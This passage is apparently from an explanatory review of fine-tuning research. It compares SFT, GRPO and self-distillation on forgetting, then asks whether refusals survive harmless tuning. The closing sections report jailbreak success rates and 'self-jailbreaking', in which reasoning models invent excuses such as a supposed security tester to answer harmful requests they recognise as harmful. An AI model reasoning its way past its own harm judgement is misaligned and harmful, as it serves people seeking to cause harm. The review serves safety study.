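| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The gentler recipe removed most of the damage in every row. With the original recipe, SFT lost at least 20 points more than GRPO on other tasks. The gentler recipe reduced that difference to at most four points, and on the larger model SFT lost slightly less than GRPO.

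SFT fully matched GRPO only in the first row, where the GRPO gain varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. In the second row, the two methods retained about the same amount, but GRPO learned more. On the 1-billion-weight model, GRPO still forgot less, and on MMLU it also learned more. Careful settings therefore closed most of the gap that Chen and colleagues reported, but GRPO kept a small advantage on the smaller model.

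The design favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues searched for a good SFT recipe but ran GRPO with only one. GRPO might do better if its settings were searched as thoroughly. Joshi and colleagues also left out Countdown, the puzzle task on which SFT had done severe damage, because the published example answers contain no reasoning steps. Training on thousands of such answers may teach a model to stop reasoning altogether, which could explain part of the Countdown SFT model's collapse on ordinary requests.

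### Learning on-policy from example answers

Most of the new experiments compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) rather than with GRPO. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed SDFT in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* for developers who have example answers but no grader. Two of them had also worked on *RL's Razor*, and they wanted the retention they had seen with reinforcement learning without having to define a reward.

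Suppose the insurer has letters and the replies its claims handlers wrote. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model being tuned, called the student, reads a letter and writes its own answer.
2. A teacher, which is a slightly older version of the same model, reads the letter together with the handler's reply and an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the training program compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to every possible next token.
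4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. It moves the teacher's weights a small way towards the student's.

In symbols, with y* for the handler's reply, ŷ for the student's answer and π_T for the teacher, the loss is

$$L_{SDFT} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t KL\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

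The student trains on its own answers, as in GRPO, and never directly on the handler's text. Each token gets its own correction, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one score. One answer per letter is enough because the method doesn't compare answers within a group.

In the last step, the teacher's new weights are an average of its old weights, weighted 1 − α, and the student's weights, weighted α. With α at 0.01, a change in the student reaches half strength in the teacher after about 70 updates. This delay matters, since the student learned less when Shenfeld and colleagues kept the teacher fixed, and training became unstable when they used the student's current weights as the teacher.

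The method depends on the model doing better with an example in view. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% when shown the example answer. Because the example contains the solution, that score is less informative than how close the teacher (the model shown the example) stayed to the original model. The teacher's answers were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model tuned by SFT, so the student was trained toward a nearer target.

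Chen and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it minimises KL(model‖target). SDFT, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, also preserves them, but it minimises KL in the opposite direction at each token. Shenfeld and colleagues derived SDFT from KL(student‖teacher) but used KL(teacher‖student), as in the formula above, because it worked better. Training on the model's own answers is therefore a more likely explanation for the preserved abilities than the direction of KL.

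In the original experiments, SDFT beat SFT on both the new task and the old benchmarks. After training on chemistry questions, the SFT model scored 66.2% on the new task and the SDFT model scored 70.2%. The average score on six old benchmarks was 65.5% before training, and it fell to 53.4% with SFT and 64.5% with SDFT. But Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method by accuracy on the new task alone.

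Joshi and colleagues showed how much the choice of SFT settings can matter on the tool-use task. An aggressive setting scored 67.35% and a gentler one 66.32%, a difference of one question on the 97-question test. On the old benchmarks, the model averaged 65.0% before tuning, 54.3% after aggressive SFT and 63.5% after gentler SFT. SDFT averaged 64.4% on those benchmarks and matched the aggressive SFT model on tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues had included the gentler setting in their search, but a developer who kept whichever run did best on the new task would have rejected it, losing about nine points on the old benchmarks to get one more tool-use question right.

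The same change helped when the group trained on two tasks in turn, chemistry and then tool use. With aggressive settings, SFT reached 64.3% on tool use but lost most of what it had learned about chemistry. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches in the second stage, it kept the chemistry and the old abilities about as well as SDFT did. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing as much forgetting as the original paper reported, even when they picked SFT settings purely for gain on the new task, and they don't know why.

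### Two rules for picking a model

If developers shouldn't choose by the new task alone, they need another rule. Joshi and colleagues propose two. The simpler one, joint utility, adds up the changes on both sides:

$$U = \text{gain} - \text{drop}$$

The other sets a forgetting budget ε. The developer takes the setting with the largest gain among those whose drop is at most ε. This suits a business that can say in advance how much loss it would accept.

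Joint utility is easy to use but crude, since losing nine points on one of the nine old abilities counts the same as gaining one point less on the new task. An insurer that relied on its model for arithmetic as well as letters would want to weight arithmetic more heavily or set a separate limit on how far it could fall.

The researchers applied both rules to Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry, tool use and questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a multiple-choice test for American lawyers. They trained SFT with 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three batch sizes, and SDFT with the same 21 combinations at each of two values of α. For chemistry and the bar exam, they chose settings using part of the test questions and reported scores on the rest. The tool-use test was too small to divide, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated.

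Joint utility picked models with these gains and drops:

| Task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT and SFT were practically tied on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT was clearly better, with a larger gain and just over half the drop in old abilities. When the drop was limited to three points, the gap on the bar exam widened, with SFT gaining only 7.3 points and SDFT gaining 18.5. Under a two-point limit, both gained little on the bar exam (7.3 points for SFT and 8.6 for SDFT). Results on chemistry and tool use were close under both limits, though SFT was ahead on chemistry under the two-point limit.

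SDFT also needed this kind of selection. When the researchers chose SFT settings by chemistry accuracy alone, SFT gained another 2.2 points in chemistry and lost another 7.1 elsewhere. With settings chosen the same way, SDFT gained another 1.3 points in chemistry and lost another 3.2 elsewhere. On the bar exam, it gained another 0.1 points and lost another 3.1 elsewhere.

The bar exam results are the strongest evidence in these experiments that on-policy training still has an advantage SFT can't match. The SFT model's score on MATH fell by about 19 points and the SDFT model's by about 2, though both lost about 23 points on IFEval. SDFT also did better on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it gained 24.6 points and lost 3.0, while SFT gained 19.9 and lost 5.3.

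The bar exam also had the smallest training set. Two passes through its 1,501 examples in batches of 16 make about 190 updates, compared with about 330 for chemistry and 510 for tool use. SFT may have needed a high learning rate because it had so few updates. Many of the test questions also reword training questions, so part of the gain is recall.

On all three tasks, the learning rate had to rise further with SDFT than with SFT to turn a mild drop (over 2 points) into a catastrophic one (over 12). Past that point, SDFT's losses were smaller than SFT's, especially on tool use and the bar exam. This is useful to anyone who can't try many settings, but Joshi and colleagues reported that training with SDFT takes about 1.9 times the resources of SFT, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured about four times the running time.

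Joshi and colleagues suggest a shorter search that starts with the smallest batch size and a middling learning rate, then tries lower rates if the drop exceeds two points and higher ones if it doesn't. When they applied it afterwards to their own SFT results, it needed four runs instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam, its choice had 2.7 points less utility than the best one.

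They don't establish whether reinforcement fine-tuning with an automatic grader works across as wide a range of settings as SDFT. Their only evidence on GRPO is the four reruns, so it is not yet known whether the remaining advantage of on-policy training is larger or smaller for a model tuned with a grader.

### How gentle is gentle enough?

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested that a lower learning rate helps models retain old abilities during supervised tuning. It tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion weights on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations based on patient notes. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8% on the new task and 38.1% on a mix of instruction following, school mathematics and programming. At 0.000001, their average on the new task was 2.4 points lower, at 53.4%, but their average on the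 general mix was 31 points higher, at 69.2%.

The higher of those two learning rates did severe damage there, yet it is lower than the 0.00001 to 0.00003 that did little harm in the chemistry and tool-use experiments. No single value therefore counts as "low" in every experiment. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from sweeps over several models and tasks, in which the learning rate changed both how much each model forgot and which abilities suffered, in ways that varied from case to case.

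A lower learning rate can also reduce how much the model learns of the new task, as Chen and colleagues found when they cut theirs tenfold. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) shows the same tradeoff on another kind of task. After ordinary SFT on Galician, Qwen3-4B won or tied 89.0% of comparisons with the untuned model but lost an average of 14.3 points on four general benchmarks. With a small learning rate, it lost only 0.7 points but won or tied just 77.5% of comparisons. Since 50% means no improvement, the small rate produced nearly a third less improvement than ordinary SFT.

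*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this trade-off. They trained small language models, with 6 million weights, on English text, then tuned them on Spanish at various learning rates until all reached the same loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but only down to a certain rate. Below that, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed without reducing forgetting further.

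If the learning rate times the number of steps needed is roughly constant, cutting the learning rate tenfold requires ten times the steps. Chen and colleagues allowed only five times as many epochs, so by this rule their run at the lower learning rate stopped halfway. The bar-exam model would need about ten epochs at a fifth of its learning rate. Joshi and colleagues tested at most three, on chemistry, where the third epoch added a little. But the rule may not apply here, because it comes from tiny models learning from plentiful text. A model trained for ten epochs on 1,501 questions could also memorise them.

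Stopping early isn't a substitute for a lower learning rate, because Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting started early in their aggressive runs. Watching the loss on the new task won't help either. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) compared models tuned to the same SFT loss and found that large and small steps lead to qualitatively different models.

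Much of the damage from aggressive SFT is to the model's ability to produce a usable answer. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response, such as a program or a mathematical solution, and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. The tuned models may still have much of the knowledge but fail to use it, and the researchers suggest checking this with multiple-choice versions of the written-response tests.

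### Showing the model its old behaviour

Marek and colleagues also found a way to avoid the trade between speed and retention. They add a second term to the SFT loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new task}} + \lambda \, KL(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{tuned})$$

The second term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that covers ordinary text unrelated to the new task. The model itself can generate this text. Given only the marker that begins a document, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct writes passages that resemble its original training data, such as the opening of a medical abstract or a few lines of code. When the researchers tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the penalty, the miniature models also forgot little at high learning rates.

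Mixing in ordinary text worked much less well than the penalty. When Marek and colleagues added documents from another model's training data and trained on them with the usual SFT loss, the Llama model forgot more than it did with no extra text. They suggest that the model was learning a second unfamiliar body of text, whereas the penalty only discourages changes to its predictions. The penalised runs used SFT throughout, which is further evidence that a model can learn from someone else's answers without forgetting.

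The method fails when the model has no spare capacity. A 6-million-weight model that had trained on 20 tokens of text per weight learned Spanish without losing English. In another model of the same size, which had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, whatever λ the researchers used. Small open models often train for a very long time, so they may be closer to this limit. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation for forgetting, because the 14-billion-weight model in Joshi and colleagues' tests also forgot catastrophically at aggressive settings.

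### What the example answers contain

SFT also depends on data quality in ways that training with a grader partly avoids. Lin and colleagues found that models tolerated higher learning rates when the examples contained only a label, without reasoning steps. They attribute this to "hard" tokens, meaning tokens to which the model assigned low probability. Most tokens in their medical examples were easy, and the few hard ones caused the large updates.

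Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, attribute the forgetting to tokens where the model is nearly certain of one word but the training example has another, such as when a model about to write "ball" is trained to write "truncated icosahedron". A model's own answers rarely contain such tokens, because it mostly writes what it already finds likely. When Diao and colleagues left the worst of these tokens out of the training loss, the model's general abilities hardly fell.

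Leaving tokens out also discards some of what the model could learn from the examples, so the group's final method weights each token according to how uncertain the model is at that point. On Qwen3-4B, the average drop over three general tests shrank from 4.6 points to 1.0, and the mathematics average barely changed (69.3% against 69.4%). On a 32-billion-parameter model, the drop shrank from 3.2 points to 1.1.

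Lin and colleagues had proposed a related method, which gives less weight to every token the model finds unlikely. In their own tests at the higher learning rate, it raised general ability from 38.1% to 50.2%. When Diao and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B, the model lost 4.9 points, slightly more than with plain SFT, and learned less mathematics. These rankings depend heavily on who tunes the competing methods, and so do comparisons between SFT and GRPO.

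Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, doubt that better settings or data can be enough. They argue that the problem is the SFT loss itself, which specifies one correct token at a time and does little to control how the model's internal response shifts towards all the others. Their alternative loss controls that shift directly and uses about 1.3 times as much compute as SFT.

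Training on example answers can harm a model even when every answer is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple classifier in which several words express the same answer. Suppose the insurer's handlers always write "motor" for car claims but use "household", "home" and "property" equally often for the rest. Before tuning, the model splits each category's probability evenly among three words. For one older letter, it gives 54% to the household words and 46% to the motor words. Each household word has 18% and each motor word about 15%, so the model's top choice is right.

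SFT teaches the model to put all its motor probability on one word. If this carries over to the older letter, "motor" gets 46% and becomes more likely than any household word, although the total for each category hasn't changed. No such preference develops in the idealised version of reinforcement that Liang and colleagues analyse. Real reinforcement uses a limited number of sampled answers, so some preference can arise by chance. The proof also assumes that the training letters differ systematically from a neutral mix and that the handlers' wording is more uniform for one category than for the other. If handlers used an agreed word for each category, the second assumption would not hold.

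The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that SFT usually trains on one correct answer per question, while reinforcement fine-tuning trains on several. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve kinds of general reasoning. Because they started from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, their results are more about how well new skills transfer than about whether old abilities are lost.

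Reinforcement fine-tuning with eight attempts per question raised the average score on the general tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one answer per question did worse. SFT worked better with answers from a reinforcement-tuned version of the same model than with answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mix of the two worked better than either. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score roughly 10%. This suggests that the model had stopped giving answers the scoring program could read.

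Hou and colleagues then increased the number of answers used for SFT from 15,000 to about 138,000, as many as they had used for reinforcement tuning. SFT now matched the reinforcement-tuned model, even though some 98,000 of the added answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that wrong answers often contain sound intermediate steps. SFT did better than reinforcement tuning when 90% of the answers came from the reinforcement-tuned model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. However, a customer couldn't easily use this mix to avoid reinforcement tuning, because most of the answers came from a model already tuned that way.

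## Do refusals of harmful requests survive tuning on a harmless task?

With suitable settings and data, supervised tuning can preserve most of a model's general abilities, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests. It could do mathematics as well as before and also start explaining how to write malware. The insurer's training data contain nothing harmful, so any such change would be unintended and easy to miss.

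### What supervised tuning does to refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Alpaca and Dolly contain only text, while LLaVA-Instruct adds images. These are the harmfulness rates before and after, counting only the replies that GPT-4 gave its worst rating:

| Model | Training data | Before tuning | After tuning |
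|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The tuned models were consistently worse at refusing some kinds of harmful request, including those involving malware, economic harm, political campaigning and fraud.

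The Llama runs in the table used the officially recommended learning rate and a batch size of 128. The harmfulness rate generally rose when the researchers raised the learning rate and shrank the batches. This doesn't necessarily contradict Joshi and colleagues, whose gentler recipe used small batches, because they also lowered the learning rate and found small batches safe only below the rate at which abilities begin to collapse. More passes through the data didn't reliably make the models more harmful, probably because overtrained models also get worse at answering harmful requests.

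Alpaca and Dolly might weaken refusals because every example shows a model doing what a user asked. Tuning on a narrow, harmless task also seems to weaken them. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) used SFT with LoRA to tune two models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, then sent them harmful requests from three public collections. The attack success rate, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, was 39% to 46% for Gemma-2-2B and 34% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper doesn't list the untuned models' rates beside these figures, but its separate analysis of the Llama model starts at 7%.

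The rates were 33% to 38% after tuning the Llama model on medical questions and 35% to 40% after tuning it on general instructions, so tuning on arithmetic was no safer than tuning on data that teach a model to comply with requests. The tuned models could still recognise harm, scoring about 0.9 out of 1 on a measure of whether a reply shows awareness that the request is inappropriate.

Asif and Amiri attribute the damage to shifts in a few directions of the model's internal activity that govern refusal. Their method penalizes movement along those directions and trains small edits to the internal activity instead of the weights. After arithmetic training with this method, attacks on the Llama model succeeded between 3.5% and 5% of the time, and its arithmetic accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 81.0% for LoRA. So supervised fine-tuning can leave refusals largely intact if the developer takes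 steps to protect them. The experiments didn't include reinforcement fine-tuning.

### Six models tuned by reward and two by example

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety of eight tuned Qwen2.5 models, six trained through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and two through SFT. The researchers, from Duke University and Amazon, trained three of the reinforcement models and took the other five models from public releases. One model was tuned on coding and the rest on mathematics.

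The researchers gave 1,418 harmful requests to each tuned model and to the model it started from. BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful prompts, supplied 1,000 of them. The rest were 178 requests for hate speech, 100 that raised physical dangers, 100 harmful questions from an earlier safety dataset and 40 on polarising topics such as immigration. Two classifiers judged the answers. One scored each answer's harm from 0 to 4. The other, from the HarmBench test suite, labelled each answer harmful or not, and the harmfulness rates below come from this classifier.

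On average, the harmfulness rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement fine-tuning and rose by 24.75 points after supervised fine-tuning. The mean harm score fell by 0.019 and rose by 0.828, respectively. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement with a verifiable reward avoids the usual loss of safety, and that the deciding factor is whether the reward can be verified.

The averages conceal a lot of variation. These are the harmfulness rates for each model over all 1,418 requests, calculated from the published rates for the five sets:

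| Starting model | Tuned by | Task | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | Mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | Mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++ | Mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | Code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | Mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO | Mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
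| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | Mathematics | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | Mathematics | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average fall in harmfulness after reinforcement fine-tuning comes entirely from the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four became slightly more harmful, by 2.4 points on average, though this was a far smaller rise than in either SFT model.

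Even the largest fall in harmful answers may not reflect better refusals. The rate for the model tuned with REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, fell from 59.8% to 39.4% on the HarmBench classifier, but its mean harm score fell only from 2.78 to 2.69. Its accuracy on MATH500 also dropped, from 63.6% to 57.8%. The classifier doesn't count harmful answers that are vague or very short, so a model that had become less coherent could have a lower rate without refusing more requests.

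Three of the six reinforcement models also had little safety to lose. Qwen2.5-7B had only its initial training on text, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave harmful answers to most of the requests. An August 2026 study of fine-tuning after activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, suggests that reward training may preserve a model's existing behaviour, whether good or bad.

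The remaining models were built on the "Instruct" versions, which started with much lower harmfulness rates. The two trained on mathematics learned very little. The 7-billion-weight model went from 77.2% to 76.2% on MATH500, and the 32-billion-weight model went from 81.6% to 82.2%, a gain of three problems. The two SFT models started from the same 32-billion-weight model and reached 93.2% and 91.6%. On AIME 2024, a harder competition test, they scored 60.0% and 53.3%, compared with 16.7% after reinforcement. The reinforcement models that learned a lot of mathematics started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Apart from possibly the coding model, whose coding accuracy the study doesn't report, no model both started with a low harmfulness rate and learned much through reinforcement.

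The three models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct make the fairest comparison, because they share a starting point. The harmfulness rate rose by 4 points after reinforcement and by 15 and 34 points after SFT, a difference much too large to be noise. But the SFT models were trained on long reasoning traces written by other models, while the reinforcement model was trained on its own answers to school mathematics problems. The models therefore differ in data, length of reasoning and amount learned as well as in method. The choice of examples clearly matters a great deal, since the two SFT models differ by 19 points, more than the 11 points between the better of them and the reinforcement model.

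The statistical test is also weaker support than it looks. It tests only for an increase in harm, and after reinforcement the p-values were 0.971 for the score and 1.000 for the rate. The pooled answers therefore contain no sign of an average increase, but this doesn't show that each model stayed safe, and one of them probably didn't. On the BeaverTails requests, the harmfulness rate of the group's own 32-billion-parameter reinforcement model rose from 0.099 to 0.157. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.01, so the rise is nearly four times the margin expected from chance. The model's rate hardly changed on the four smaller sets.

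The test prompts also ended with an instruction to think step by step and left out the system message and formatting that a deployed product would normally use. The researchers used the same wording when training their own models with reinforcement learning. When they tried a plainer template on their 32-billion-parameter model, the harm scores changed, so the figures may not carry over to a chatbot with its usual formatting.

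### What the safety theorem covers

Cho and colleagues support their result with a theorem. They model an answer as following one of a finite number of paths, which are roughly different ways of dealing with the prompt. Path r gives a successful answer with probability g(r) and a safe one with probability s(r). For a given prompt, the best policy under the KL-penalised reward reweights these paths in the way described earlier for single answers, with w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) as the weight of path r. The change in safety on that prompt is then

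$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{initial}}(s) = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{initial}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{initial}}(w)}$$

The covariance is positive if the paths that tend to succeed also tend to be safe, and negative if they tend to be unsafe. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and training does not change safety.

Suppose the insurer's model sorts a letter correctly half the time, and that 99% of its correct replies are safe but only 95% of its wrong ones. Tuning it until it is always correct would raise the share of safe replies to this letter from 97% to 99%. Safety would fall instead if the wrong replies were safer, as when a model declines an unanswerable question and the grader gives it no credit.

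The researchers also bound the worst case, in which success and safety are related in some unknown way. The change in safety can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence between the trained and initial policies, another measure of how far the probabilities have moved. The size of this limit depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. In their runs, they set β to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-weight models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-weight one, 1/500 and 1/50 of the value Chen and colleagues used. With a penalty that weak, the best policy gives almost only right answers.

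If the initial model is right with probability p, each right answer then becomes 1/p times as likely and each wrong one disappears. The bound works out as

$$|\text{change in safety}| \leq \sqrt{\chi^2} = \sqrt{p \cdot \frac{1}{p^2} - 1} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{p} - 1}$$

At p = 0.5 this bound equals 1, which excludes nothing because safety is itself a probability between 0 and 1. At p = 0.9, where the model already answers correctly nine times in ten, the bound still allows safety to change by 33 percentage points. A tighter limit is 1 − p, because only the wrong answers disappear and they made up that share of the total. This limit is 50 points at p = 0.5 and 10 points at p = 0.9.

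A more basic limitation is that the theorem, like the reweighting result behind it, covers only the prompts used in training. For a model learning arithmetic, it describes how safe the answers to arithmetic problems will be, and nearly all of those were already safe. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward is zero outside the target task, which would make success and safety independent there. That would protect refusals if training also computed the KL penalty on harmful requests, because the best policy would then leave the answers to those requests unchanged. Without such requests in the training data, refusals can change only through shared weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also has no counterpart for SFT, so it can't explain why the SFT models did worse.

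The claim that refusals survive because the reward is verifiable also lacks direct support, since the experiment didn't include reinforcement with any other kind of reward.

### Matched runs, with safety inside an average

Chen and colleagues come closer to a controlled test, since they tuned the same models by both methods and included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. But their main results average the drops on these with the drops on three tests of ability, so the drop in safety could be larger than the average.

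After GRPO tuning on MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B had an average drop of −0.2 points, which is a total gain of one point across the five tests. If it had lost 10 points on each of the two safety tests, it would have had to gain a total of 21 points on the three ability tests, none of which was the training task. That is unlikely, so refusals probably survived this run more or less intact. The same goes for the other GRPO runs with average drops close to zero.

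SFT on the same task almost certainly made Llama less safe. Its scores fell by an average of 38.5 points across five tests, or 192.5 points in total. Other runs in the study limit how much of that loss could have come from two of the ability tests. GRPO raised Llama's Countdown score by 60.4 points, so that score started at 39.6% or below, and SFT raised its IFEval score by 25.2 points, so that score started at 74.8% or below. Even if both fell to zero, another 78 points must have come from MATH and the two safety tests, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is very unlikely to have scored that high on MATH before tuning.

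The instruction-following runs are less reassuring for reinforcement. After GRPO on IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B dropped an average of 3.4 points across five tests, or 17 in total. That is consistent with a loss of 8.5 points on each of the two safety tests and none elsewhere, but also with no loss of safety at all. Under plain REINFORCE the average drop was 7.7 points, which could mean a loss of 19 points on each safety test. Training a model to follow prompts precisely could plausibly make it more compliant in general, but the five-test average is weak evidence of whether it did.

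The reruns by Joshi and colleagues suggest that gentler settings protect refusals in supervised tuning too. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU, these settings changed the average result over the same mix of tests from a 33.0-point drop to a 0.6-point gain. If the gently tuned model had lost 10 points on each safety test, its other scores would have had to rise by 23 points in total. The averages for the smaller Llama model allow a larger difference between the methods. On IFEval, the average drop was 3.9 points with gentle SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. If no other scores rose, the SFT model could have lost nearly 10 points on each safety test, and the GRPO model less than one.

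Joshi and colleagues' larger comparison of SFT and self-distillation used nine kinds of test, counting WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest separately. Both require written responses, and most of the damage appeared on tests of that kind. A developer who checked a tuned model only with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss a serious loss of refusals.

They also found that scores on most of the nine tests rose and fell together as the settings changed. Using only MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest led them to the same choice of settings as using all nine tests, for both methods and all three training tasks. This suggests that settings harsh enough to damage refusals usually damage other abilities as well. But a model with intact abilities may still have damaged refusals. After the best SFT run on chemistry questions, the average drop across the nine tests was only 1.4 points, but that is 12.6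 points in total, which could include a 6-point loss on each of the safety tests.

### Reasoning past a refusal

"Forgetting" may not describe what happens to some of these models. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that had learned from mathematics, science or programming problems to write out their reasoning before answering. They sent each model the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, allowed it 500 tokens of reasoning, and had GPT-5 rate each final answer from 1 to 5. They counted any score above 1 as a successful attack.

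Attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. The threshold for success is low, because a score of 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only 5s. But the low threshold can't explain the difference, since the researchers scored both groups of models the same way.

In many cases the reasoning contained a justification for going ahead. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model noted the problem, then speculated that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this, and gave detailed advice. Other models assumed that the question was hypothetical, educational or for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending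 on the model. In more than 85% of those cases, the model had already identified the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning. When asked directly whether each request was safe, the models correctly classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. This is consistent with the high awareness scores in Asif and Amiri's arithmetic experiment.

The habit has no obvious source in the training data. The s1.1 models learned from about 1,000 worked problems, and the researchers found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples.

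To find the cause inside s1.1-7B, the researchers compared its parent model's internal activity under contrasting instructions. They identified one direction associated with compliance and another with perceiving a request as harmful. At the end of a harmful request, before the tuned model had written any reasoning, its activity already pointed strongly towards compliance, while the parent model's pointed strongly away from it. The tuned model's reasoning then pushed its activity further towards compliance. In 102 cases, the researchers stopped the model after a sentence of self-justification and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-justification. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed both by 0.2 or less. When the researchers artificially increased perceived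 harmfulness after a self-justifying sentence, the model refused more often.

So the model still has the knowledge it needs to refuse, but training on harmless problems has made it readier to help and has given it a way to talk itself round. The account is well supported for s1.1-7B, which learned by SFT. How far it applies to reinforcement depends on the other models:

| Training | Models |
|---|---|
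| SFT only | s1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights; DeepSeek-R1 distillations into Qwen 7B and Llama 8B |
| SFT and reinforcement | Phi-4-mini-reasoning; Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B |
| Reinforcement only | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL |
| Undocumented | rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B |

Yong and Bach list Nemotron as a reinforcement model, but they note that its developers started from a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, itself trained with SFT. Only UniReason, which was trained on 47,000 mathematics problems, is evidence about reinforcement alone. Its attack success rate was at least 60%, and its reasoning included the same kind of excuses.

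This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement on a harmless task can weaken refusals, but it comes from a single model. The researchers identify the starting model only as Qwen3, a family that includes both chat models and versions never trained to refuse, so it is unclear how readily the model refused before tuning. The models that Cho and colleagues tuned on school mathematics had far lower harmfulness rates, but they were scored by a stricter classifier and learned much less during tuning. Long reasoning may be the common factor in the worst results. Yong and Bach point to earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when researchers forced them to skip the reasoning. But long reasoning can't be the only factor, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 lost refusals after training on ordinary short answers.

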